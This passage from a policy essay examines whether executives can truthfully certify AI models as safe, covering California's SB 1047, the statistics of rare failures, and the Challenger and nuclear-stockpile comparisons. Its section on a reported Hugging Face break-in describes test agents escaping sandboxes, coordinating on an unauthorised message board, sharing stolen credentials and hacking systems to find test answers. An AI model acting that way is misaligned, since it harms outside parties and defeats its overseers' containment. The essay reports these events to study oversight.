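Premise 3 is wrong as stated, because an executive can know more than the test results. If the company releases Heron only to 40 hospitals whose staff it has checked, the executive has reason to expect few poisoners among the users, however much the model could help them. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber in this way. Restricted access can still fail, because a vetted customer can lose a password. It also would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were OpenAI's own and not a customer's.

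Monitoring can also give her grounds. Even if she cannot foresee every misuse, she may have good reason to think that her staff would notice one within hours. If the company can also withdraw the model, she might be able to certify that no fraud will run on Heron for more than a day. This works for harms that build up gradually and leave traces in the company's records. It does little against a harm that needs only one conversation, because switching Heron off does not take back instructions that a poisoner has already copied. She must also be confident that the company would withdraw a model its income depends on. She would have better grounds for that confidence if the company had decided in advance which events would lead to withdrawal and who could order it.

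The record of earlier releases is evidence from real use. If three previous versions of Heron each served millions of people for a year without a catastrophe, that is some reason to trust the next one, especially if it resembles them. But companies sell new models by promoting their new abilities, and the old versions provide no experience of those. When OpenAI released Astra, it had no earlier model at the Critical level in cybersecurity to learn from. Even for similar models, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about disasters that might happen once in a thousand years.

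The sceptic can fix premise 3 by adding all these grounds to it. Premise 4 then has to be that the grounds, even taken together, do not support such a broad claim.

### Whether the grounds are enough

The best objection to premise 4 is that all testing works from samples. A carmaker crashes a few cars into a barrier and draws conclusions about millions of journeys that no engineer has listed. Tests for listed hazards can also provide evidence about unlisted ones. A model that cannot follow a laboratory procedure, plan a fraud or write working code probably cannot do much else that is dangerous.

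The carmaker can rely on physics, because the same forces act on a car whether it hits a barrier or a tree. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting Heron's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in unforeseen uses, and the testers may have missed some of its abilities. Inferring safety from a model's general weakness is reasonable, but only the makers of weak models can do so.

The argument's scope also depends on what "adequate" means, and it must mean the same thing in premises 1 and 4. If adequate grounds must give the signatory knowledge, premise 4 is hard to deny, but Douven, Lackey and Kvanvig would reject premise 1. If adequate grounds need only make the claim reasonable to believe, almost everyone will accept premise 1, and whether premise 4 is true depends on what "safe" means.

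No well-informed executive could reasonably believe that a model with millions of users will never do serious harm, so the argument succeeds on either standard against a certificate with that meaning. If the model has been well tested, has good filters and monitoring, and has a clean record, she might reasonably believe that the risk is below a regulator's limit. On the more lenient standard, she could then truthfully certify that it is. The sceptic would reply that nobody can estimate the risk from unforeseen uses, and that reply is strong for a model much more capable than its predecessors.

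### Grounds that come only from experts

Heron's chief executive has only a summary of the tests and the word of the people who ran them. If that could never be grounds for certifying, hardly any chief executive could certify anything technical. People learn most of what they know from others. A patient, for example, can know from her doctor that her wrist is broken even if she can't read the X-ray. The law has long allowed ordinary people to rely on expert opinions, and Scalia's *Omnicare* opinion gives the examples of a jeweller's on the value of a diamond and a lawyer's on a point of law.

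If the tests do not support the claim that Heron is safe in every use, a memo from the testers does not support it either. The chief executive also has to keep to what the testers told her. If they reported that "in 300 attempts we got no more help than a search engine gives", she would go well beyond their finding by stating that "Heron will not give more help than a search engine". A one-page summary can easily leave out the difference between those two claims.

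Scalia also asked who would expect a jeweller's opinion on a point of law to rest on an educated investigation. The company's biologists can assess Heron's answers about toxins, and the security staff can assess its skill at breaking into networks, but nobody at the company is an expert on everything Heron might do. If the certificate covers all of it, the chief executive has to combine the findings and judge what they leave out, with no expert to rely on for that step.

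She also needs a reason to trust the experts that does not come from the experts themselves. Suppose all six members of the test team recommend release, and all will receive a bonus on launch day. Their agreement is weaker evidence than that of six people with nothing to gain. She could ask outsiders to repeat part of the work, compare the team's past predictions with what happened, and speak directly to anyone who disagreed. An executive who does this has better grounds than Adams, even if she cannot follow the biology.

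The evidence may also convince everyone except the person who has to sign. Lackey describes speakers who recognise that their evidence is excellent but, for some unrelated reason, cannot believe what it supports. A chief executive who lived through an accident at another company might read flawless reports on Heron and still not believe that it is safe. Lackey would allow her to state that it is safe, but if she wrote "I believe Heron is safe", she would misstate what she believes. She could truthfully write that her experts consider the claim well supported and that she is approving the release on their advice. An executive who believes the claim only because her experts told her should also disclose that, since the hospitals might otherwise suppose that she had looked into it herself.

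## How certain the signatory must be: California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's lawmakers tried to set in law how certain someone must be before certifying a powerful AI model. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Over those months the legislature tried several standards of certainty, while companies, investors and academics argued publicly about whether anyone could meet them.

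The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. From June, it covered them only if the training also cost over $100 million. It dealt with four kinds of catastrophe: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage; conduct by a model acting on its own that does as much damage and would be a crime if a person did it; and other threats of comparable severity. A model had a "hazardous capability" if it made one of these significantly easier to cause.

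### Two different signatures

The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained two certificates, which a developer would have used for very different models. Critics often wrote as though the bill contained only one, in which a developer swore that its model was safe.

Under SB 1047, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", a claim that its model had no hazardous capability. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had such a capability or might come close to having one, with a reasonable margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. A developer that made this determination before training had to send the state a certification, under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for it. The developer was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties, such as writing a safety protocol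 and keeping the means to shut the model down.

Models without a determination needed an annual certificate of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model "possesses or may reasonably possess", report the test results, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent harm. An officer could truthfully sign it for a model she considered quite dangerous, as long as the company had met its duties.

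The determination was therefore an inability claim, and the annual certificate was mostly a process certificate. Only the annual certificate came with a rule about who had to sign. But it also covered a duty to hold back a model if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use it to cause a catastrophe. An officer who certified compliance with every duty also certified, perhaps without noticing, that the remaining risk was reasonable.

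### How the standard changed

| Text | Claim about the model | Officer's annual certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | "Positive safety determination": the developer can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | Certificate of compliance, without penalty of perjury |
| 16 April | Same test under a new name, "limited duty exemption", which developers may choose not to seek | Certificate under penalty of perjury |
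| 5 June | Exemption requires "reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | As before |
| 18 June (committee proposal) | No exemption; the safety protocol must give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Under penalty of perjury; the officer must also describe how she checked |
| Late August (final) | No exemption; the developer must take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | "Statement of compliance", without penalty of perjury |

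On 16 April, the California Legislature renamed the "positive safety determination" the "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate because the old one sounded like a finding that a model was safe, when its effect was to exempt the developer from some duties. The Legislature also changed "shall" to "may", so a developer no longer had to consider whether its model qualified. Even under the earlier text, a developer unable to make the determination could say so and take on the other duties.

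A developer needs a reason to dismiss a possibility before excluding it, whereas reasonable assurance requires good evidence that the model lacks the ability. A developer may have such evidence even if one or two odd results remain unexplained. In June the California Legislature added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This limited how much certainty the state could demand but set no minimum. An executive who was 80% sure that her model could not help to build a nerve agent could not have told from the text whether that was enough.

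Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives two reasons. First, the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them altogether. Second, the committee found it confusing that developers should judge a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they had decided that it qualified.

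The Chamber had misread the bill. A developer without an exemption could still train its model if it took the required precautions, and it could claim the exemption afterwards based on its tests. It could also qualify before training by showing that the new model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. Few companies would use this second route, because it meant spending $100 million on a model no more capable than an old, harmless one.

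The last change, in August, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that the change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Courts already use reasonable care in negligence cases, where it means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The final text listed four considerations for judging it: how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

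### One ambiguous test result

Suppose Heron's developer wants to know whether the model could black out a city. It hires three security experts, who give Heron extra training to bring out its skills and have it attack a simulated power grid 200 times. Heron never cuts the power, but in run 137 it gets into the control room's computers, and the simulation crashes before it can do anything there. Two of the experts think it would have caused a blackout within minutes. The third thinks it guessed a password by luck and would have got no further.

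If the law required certainty, the chief executive could not sign, even without run 137, because 200 failed attempts do not prove that the next one will fail.

Under the April wording, she must be able to rule out that Heron has this ability or may come close to it. She cannot do that when two of her three experts think Heron was minutes from success. She would have to forgo the determination, comply with the bill's other duties and have an officer file the annual certificate.

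Suppose she has the simulation repaired and orders 500 more runs with twice as much time, and Heron never reaches the control room again. Nobody can explain run 137, so she still can't rule out that it showed a real ability. But she could make a fair case for reasonable assurance that Heron lacks that ability. The case isn't overwhelming, because a patient attacker can also try 700 times. She also may not count Heron's filters in its favour, because the bill's "posttraining modifications" included removing safeguards, so the exemption depended on what the model could do without them.

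The reasonable care standard concerns what the company did. Its staff recorded run 137, repaired the simulation, repeated the test and consulted outsiders. If they also limited who could use Heron for work on power grids, most people would probably say they had been careful, whatever explains run 137. Filters count under this standard because the bill's final text allowed the testing procedure to take safeguards into account.

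An officer could truthfully sign the annual certificate under every version of the bill, provided that it mentioned run 137. The April text covered abilities the model "may reasonably possess", which would include one suggested by an unexplained entry into a control room. An officer who knew about the run and wrote that the tests had found no sign of such an ability would be lying.

### Perjury and honest mistakes

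The penalty of perjury frightened people more than anything else in the bill. Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The free-market R Street Institute published an open letter from opponents, the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which warned of criminal liability for actions beyond developers' control.

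Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a defence of the bill from the Washington research institute, explains that to prove perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the defendant willfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. Wiener told the bill's critics that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and said the same of harm a model causes and wrong predictions about its performance. Baker, who certified his model on good evidence before a hospital technician proved him wrong, would not have been guilty of perjury. Adams, who signed without opening the file, probably wouldn't have been either, because she believed what she signed. The threat of perjury therefore deters lying much more than it deters signing without reading.

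The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful argument in a letter to Wiener in August. It accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but pointed out that the legal test is "willfulness", which it explained as being willing to do the act while knowing the facts. The firm called it an "untenable challenge" for officers to swear to matters that nobody can state precisely, such as the size of the harms a model might cause, when they could be prosecuted for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

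The letter exaggerates the danger. The certificate covered harms that a model "may reasonably" cause, which leaves out far-fetched ones, and an officer who overlooks a risk does not knowingly make a false statement. The letter's argument is stronger in a case like run 137, where the officer knows the facts and must choose how to describe them. If she writes "one anomalous partial result" and a prosecutor calls it a break-in, a jury might have to decide whether she lied or only understated what happened. Brookings mentions the fear that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the provision, but adds that perjury charges are rare and convictions even rarer.

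A separate clause of the bill, unrelated to perjury, dealt with honest mistakes about the determination. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March text, already describes it. A developer that made a good-faith error still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. The clause could therefore protect a developer that found its mistake in tests after training, but not one whose customer discovered a dangerous ability a year after release.

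For such late discoveries, much would have depended on whether the original determination was "unreasonable". It was unreasonable if it turned out wrong because the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if a developer of a comparable model, or one of several official and independent bodies, had already identified it by the time of release. If a competitor had warned before release that power-grid simulations tend to crash just as a model succeeds, Heron's developer could not have claimed that the weakness was unforeseeable. If nobody had noticed the problem, the mistake would have been much easier to defend.

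The final bill had no perjury provision and no good-faith clause. Calvin wrote that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply instead. By then the bill hardly needed a clause to protect honest mistakes, because a developer can take reasonable care and still be wrong.

### Which objections hold

Many opponents argued that the bill asked for certainty. The letter that R Street published said developers would have to "guarantee", even before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. Researchers at Caltech called the required level of confidence "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, said coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model".

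These objections are right that nobody can be certain a general-purpose model is safe, but the bill did not require certainty. Brookings concedes the first point because testers struggle to bring out everything a model can do and their methods are still developing. The sceptic's argument that nobody could truthfully certify such a model as safe reaches a similar conclusion. According to Brookings, though, the bill already required only reasonable assurance when the Caltech letter appeared. The R Street letter mentions both the exemption and the $100 million threshold, a combination found in the June text, so its signatories were probably attacking a version that expressly ruled out full certainty as the standard. Seeking the exemption was also optional.

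Some of the objections still apply when the standard is reasonable assurance. If testers cannot bring out everything a model can do, their evidence that it lacks an ability is incomplete even under a modest standard. An executive might still have reasonable assurance about a model that failed even easy versions of a task, but she would have much less about one that sometimes came close to succeeding.

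The allowance for later modifications was a bigger problem. Under one threshold that the Assembly committee examined, the original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee cautiously cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. OpenAI's guidance implied that a model's behaviour begins to change after extra training on roughly 200,000 tokens. The original developer could therefore be responsible for a vast range of altered models that it had never seen. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of all of them, writing "It is not clear that this is possible."

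The committee was right to worry, especially about models with public weights. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If the company keeps Heron's weights private, its executive might give reasonable assurance about the model as customers can use it, but could hardly do so about a stolen copy.

Andreessen Horowitz also complained that there were no standard measures of AI safety. Without them, two executives could disagree about whether the same evidence amounted to reasonable assurance, and neither would be obviously wrong. A regulator could have reduced this problem by stating which tests a model must fail, how often, and with how much help, but no one had done so before the exemption was removed.

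The firm's best objection was that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, which would make the list useless. It cited research on company accounts in which, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by financial analysts. Lowering the standard of certainty does not help with this, and the objection applies to the final bill too. If Heron's statement lists 300 dangers, officials may never notice run 137 on page 84. A legislature could ask the officer to rank the dangers, or to name the test result that worried her most.

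### What reasonable care gave up

A company can take reasonable care and still produce a dangerous model. Suppose Heron's developer and a rival both do everything experts recommend, and the rival's model turns out to be able to black out a city. Both executives can truthfully say that they took reasonable care. If the rival had claimed the June exemption, it would have told the state that its model lacked this ability and would now have to admit that this was wrong. Officials would have learned from the June certification what the developer had concluded about its model, but they would learn from a finding of reasonable care only how the developer had behaved.

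Reasonable care also depends partly on what other developers do. The bill's final text made a comparison with their safety protocols relevant but not conclusive. If every company stops testing after 200 runs, a company that does the same will look fairly careful, even if 200 runs are too few. Brookings seems right that the change to reasonable care probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more legally certain, since courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years.

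Brookings thought that a different amendment, which Anthropic had requested, did more to weaken the bill. It limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. An officer's careless statement about a model that had not yet hurt anyone would not have led to a fine under the bill, though the attorney general could still have asked a court for an order. The first statement was also not due until 30 days after release, so people could have been using Heron for a month before anyone signed a statement about it.

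Still, the California Legislature kept a useful requirement from the June proposals. To show how she had verified compliance, the signing officer had to state which materials she had reviewed, what testing supported the statement, and which outsiders she had relied on. Adams would have had to admit that she had reviewed nothing, or make up a review. This requirement would probably have done more than the threat of perjury to make officers look at the evidence. The officer also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not prevent a catastrophe, so Clark, who was 99% sure, could have disclosed the remaining 1% of doubt there.

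The final bill also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the annual statement covered compliance with that ban. An officer signing for Heron would have had to conclude that the risk left after run 137, the extra tests and the filters was reasonable, not just that the company had been careful. The bill gave no figure for how much risk was reasonable.

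## Certifying outcomes when harms are unlisted or rare

An officer who certifies that Heron's remaining risk is reasonable needs some idea of how large that risk is. An outcome certificate makes this need explicit, because it commits her to a claim about what Heron will do. Two examples are "Heron will not help anyone to make a nerve agent before the end of August" and "Heron gives a wrong dose in fewer than one in 1,000 answers". A hospital would rather have either of these than an account of how careful the company was. Outcome certificates are hard to sign because Heron may do harm in a way nobody thought to test, and because a known harm may be too rare to show up in any number of tests the company could afford.

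### Why nobody can show that a hazard list is complete

Engineers have several ways of listing hazards. They study past accidents and ask what would happen if each part of a design failed. They also work backwards from a disaster, such as an explosion, to everything that could cause it. In a chemical plant, a team may apply prompts such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to every pipe, and ask what happens if the acid flows too fast or the wrong way. AI developers rely more on expert opinion. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI draws up risk scenarios from its own research and, where it sees fit, from the views of academics, industry bodies and governments.

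One accident can show that a list of hazards is incomplete, but showing that the list is complete requires a system simple enough for someone to check every state it can be in. A level crossing has a barrier, a warning light and a track, and an engineer can write down all their combinations in an afternoon. Heron's hazards may come from combinations of conditions that are harmless separately. Even 50 such conditions would give 19,600 combinations of three and more than two million combinations of five, and there may be more than 50.

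A company can at least estimate how many hazards it has missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams list Heron's hazards independently. One finds 20 and the other finds 25, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the hazards on the first team's list, so perhaps it found half of all the hazards, which would make 50 in total. Together the teams found 35, so about 15 would be missing.

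The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are harder to think of than others. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same problem in software. When separate teams write programs for the same job, the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Two teams of safety experts will likewise tend to miss the same strange hazards.

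Lawmakers can cover unlisted harms with a catch-all, as SB 1047 did with "other" threats of comparable severity, but testers cannot design a test for a harm that no one has specified.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off its usual safeguards and ran the models in sandboxes, closed test environments meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face, ran code on its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI explains in its technical report that they were looking for answers to the test tasks. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

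*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks may have been impossible, the models rarely gave up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned work. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

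OpenAI had already seen most of the parts of this combination, though the combination itself may have been unexpected. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in a shared software store since 12 May. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were again using the store to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

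On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the store. It took the store offline, repaired it and resumed the security tests two days later. Incident responders did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. According to the summary of the report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

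When Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

### What OpenAI had listed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time covered part of this danger. It tracked skill at cyberattacks, which the agents plainly had, but not the ability to work independently for long periods or to undermine safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists these as "research categories", areas that could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

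The Frontier Governance Framework came closer, because it listed loss of control as a hazard. OpenAI defined this to cover a model that evades its developer's controls or acts in a way that would be theft if a person did it, which describes the break-in fairly well. But OpenAI called its risk levels for this hazard "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. It applied the framework "in some cases" to models used only inside the company, and its definition of cyber risk concerned the help a model might give to malicious people. The framework did not discuss many copies of a model working together, or a safety test causing harm.

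OpenAI had a heading for the hazard, but a heading gives an executive no grounds to certify a model as safe unless someone has worked out what might happen under it and tested for that. After the incident, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### What an executive could have signed in June

If an OpenAI executive had certified on 30 June 2026 that no OpenAI model would break into another company's computers that year, her outcome certificate would have been false within two weeks.

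She might have used the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework and certified that no model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Nothing OpenAI has reported about the break-in comes near that threshold, so the certificate would still have been true after July, but it would have been useless to Hugging Face.

A third possibility was to certify only the product: "GPT-5.6 Sol, with the safeguards our customers get, will not break into other companies' systems." The incident does not refute this, because the safeguards were off. OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that running its models with its products' instructions and harness could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside a test more than a hundredfold. However, this certificate would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage. Most proposals for certification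 concern release, and OpenAI did not plan to release that model.

She could not truthfully have certified that OpenAI's sandboxes kept its models off the internet. OpenAI stated in the Frontier Governance Framework that it ran models in sandboxes that restricted outside connections by default, but agents had got around such restrictions by 26 May, and some employees knew. An executive who had not asked those employees could have signed sincerely, but she would have signed without checking, like Adams, who did not open the file.

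Anthropic, like OpenAI, found this out late. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. If Anthropic's chief executive had certified in June that the company's models had never broken into a real organisation, his statement would probably have been false when he made it.

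### How many clean tests a rare harm needs

Now suppose the hazard is on the list. Testers ask Heron for help with a nerve agent 10,000 times, and it never gives any. How often might it still give such help in use?

Let p be the probability that Heron fails on any one attempt. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The largest p that a clean record leaves open, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

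(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. So after n tests with no failures, the executive can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. If people then use Heron in this way 100 million times, there may be no failures, but the tests do not rule out 30,000. To support a failure rate of one in 100 million, the testers would need 300 million clean tests.

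The rule requires far fewer tests for common harms. If pharmacists check 3,000 typical dosing questions and find no errors, the chief executive can certify with 95% confidence that Heron gets fewer than one in 1,000 such questions wrong. If they find one error, they need about 4,750 questions to support the same claim. This kind of outcome certificate is quite practical for a hospital, which may worry about wrong doses as well as nerve agents.

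### An even chance

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but an executive may prefer to know how likely Heron is to get through the year without failing. Bayesian statistics can answer that, provided she states what she believed before the tests. Suppose she knew nothing, and treated every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses are all clean is then

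(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this probability is just over one half. After 10,000 clean tests, there is therefore about an even chance that the next 10,000 uses will all be clean, and about a one in 10,000 chance that the next 100 million will be.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same for running time. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Representing ignorance slightly differently would change the figures a little, but they point out that it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

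In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail in only one of every billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers running one copy of the system would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and that testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first one.

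An AI developer has an advantage here because it can cheaply run thousands of copies of Heron and test it much faster than customers use it. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates if a system is slow in use and quick to test. But they note that someone has to decide whether each result is correct. An expert who spent a minute on each of 300 million answers would need 2,500 working years. A program that marked one harmless answer in 1,000 as dangerous would leave about 300,000 false alarms for people to check.

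The count also restarts after a failure. If Heron fails on test 9,000 and the developer retrains it, the 8,999 clean results belong to a different model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one than it removed. Later repairs also improve reliability less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. In one military command system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

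Some engineers are less pessimistic about such numbers. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practically in all. For a general-purpose model, the dosing certificate is a plausible candidate because, unlike the nerve agent certificate, it covers errors that are easy to recognise and questions that are fairly predictable.

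### Attackers and changing use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to the other. If Heron's testers draw their 10,000 questions from ordinary customers' conversations, they learn very little about how the model responds to poisoners.

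An attacker does not choose questions at random. Suppose that one wording in ten million gets past Heron's filters. Ordinary users would stumble on such a wording about ten times in 100 million attempts. An attacker might find one in a week by repeatedly varying whatever came closest to working. If he posted it on a forum, a thousand people could copy it the next morning. Heron's failure rate would then be far higher, even though Heron itself had not changed, and test results from before the post would no longer apply.

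The agents that broke into Hugging Face passed on their discoveries in much the same way. OpenAI reports that one of them found 14 users' login credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in other tests could pick them up, so runs that were meant to be separate were no longer independent. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were able to reason, and some could reason for far longer than its customers' models can. A thousand short, isolated runs without incident would have been weak evidence about how agents would behave in these long, connected runs.

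Honest customers change how they use a model too. A bank that bought Heron in March to write letters may be using it to approve loans by July, so a sample that was representative when the executive signed may stop being representative before the certificate expires.

### What other knowledge can add

An executive can combine the test results with what she already knows about Heron and its use. Suppose experts use real attackers' methods in the 10,000 clean tests, so that the limit of 0.0003 applies to malicious questions. The company expects 100 million uses and estimates that one in 100,000 comes from someone who wants to poison people. That makes 1,000 malicious questions, which would get at most 0.3 useful answers on average. If one in 100 people who get a useful answer could make the poison, the expected number of poisonings is at most 0.003.

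That is far more reassuring than 30,000 failures, and an executive can legitimately reason this way. But each new figure needs its own evidence. The 1,000 questions might come from ten people who each keep trying until something works. The one-in-100 figure might have been estimated before Heron existed, and a good chemistry tutor could raise it.

Engineers in older fields have stronger knowledge to draw on. Littlewood and Strigini mention established theory, simple designs, small changes between versions, and building something to withstand more stress than it will meet. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Software engineers have no such assurance because software fails from particular combinations of events rather than from too much stress, so Heron might withstand 10,000 sophisticated attacks and still fail against a crude one.

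The company's record of safe releases also adds little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded every time so far. For someone who knows nothing else about the method, the chance that it succeeds again after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If three versions of Heron have served the public without a catastrophe, the fourth has a four in five chance of doing the same. The figure shouldn't be taken literally, since the executive does know something about her own company, but it shows roughly how little three successes prove. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who wants very high confidence after a modest amount of testing must have had most of that confidence before the tests began, and must be able to justify it.

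### The directors of the weapons laboratories

Some people sign statements about outcomes they cannot test directly. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but federal law requires the directors of its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, to assess every year whether the warheads in the stockpile are safe and reliable. They must also state whether any doubt is serious enough to require another explosive test.

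The directors work to a safety standard that allows a warhead at most a one-in-a-billion chance of going off by accident over its lifetime in normal storage and handling. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure would take three billion warheads stored for their whole lifetimes without an accident, so the directors must base their confidence on something other than the accident record.

Much of the evidence that a warhead is safe comes from its design. Modern warheads contain a strong lock that blocks the firing signal and, next to it, a component that heat easily destroys. In a fire, this component should fail well before the lock does, leaving the warhead unable to detonate. Engineers can measure the temperatures at which both parts fail, so they don't need to burn a billion warheads to estimate the risk. The laboratory directors also have records of more than 1,000 earlier explosive tests,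 and each year technicians take apart a sample of warheads to look for signs of ageing. The laboratories try to keep the designs close to the ones they tested.

They also learned a good deal from accidents. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a Sandia engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding.

The directors still depend on a list of the fires, crashes and lightning strikes that a warhead might be exposed to. They are also assessing weapons that their own laboratories designed, so the law requires them to appoint teams of experts to challenge their conclusions. Without explosive tests, an error about how well an old warhead would work could go unnoticed for decades. Even so, they have much better grounds for their conclusions than Heron's chief executive could have. A warhead has one design and one specified job, does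 not converse with users, and obeys physical laws that the engineers know well.

### Challenger

The approval to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows that a signatory can have several of these advantages and still approve something unsafe. The shuttle had a detailed specification, and its engineers understood rockets well. But rubber seals in its booster rockets had let hot gas through on earlier flights. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed a recommendation to launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign. A seal failed in the cold, and all seven astronauts died.

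The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

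Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the 3/n rule, that record was consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in eight, so it could not be used to choose between the engineers' estimate and the managers'. NASA would have needed 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure from the record alone. When the shuttle retired in 2011, it had lost two crews in 135 flights, or about one in every 68 flights.

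The managers also misread their evidence. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a seal, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all, so any burning was a sign that something was wrong. NASA had counted near-failures as successes, and an AI company can easily do the same. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May and no outsider complained, the company could have counted that as a failed test of its sandboxes, but it carried on.

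### Amodei's case for aviation-style rules

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the United States to regulate powerful AI models much as it regulates aircraft. Under his plan, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, qualified outsiders would have to test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Companies would have to report serious incidents promptly.

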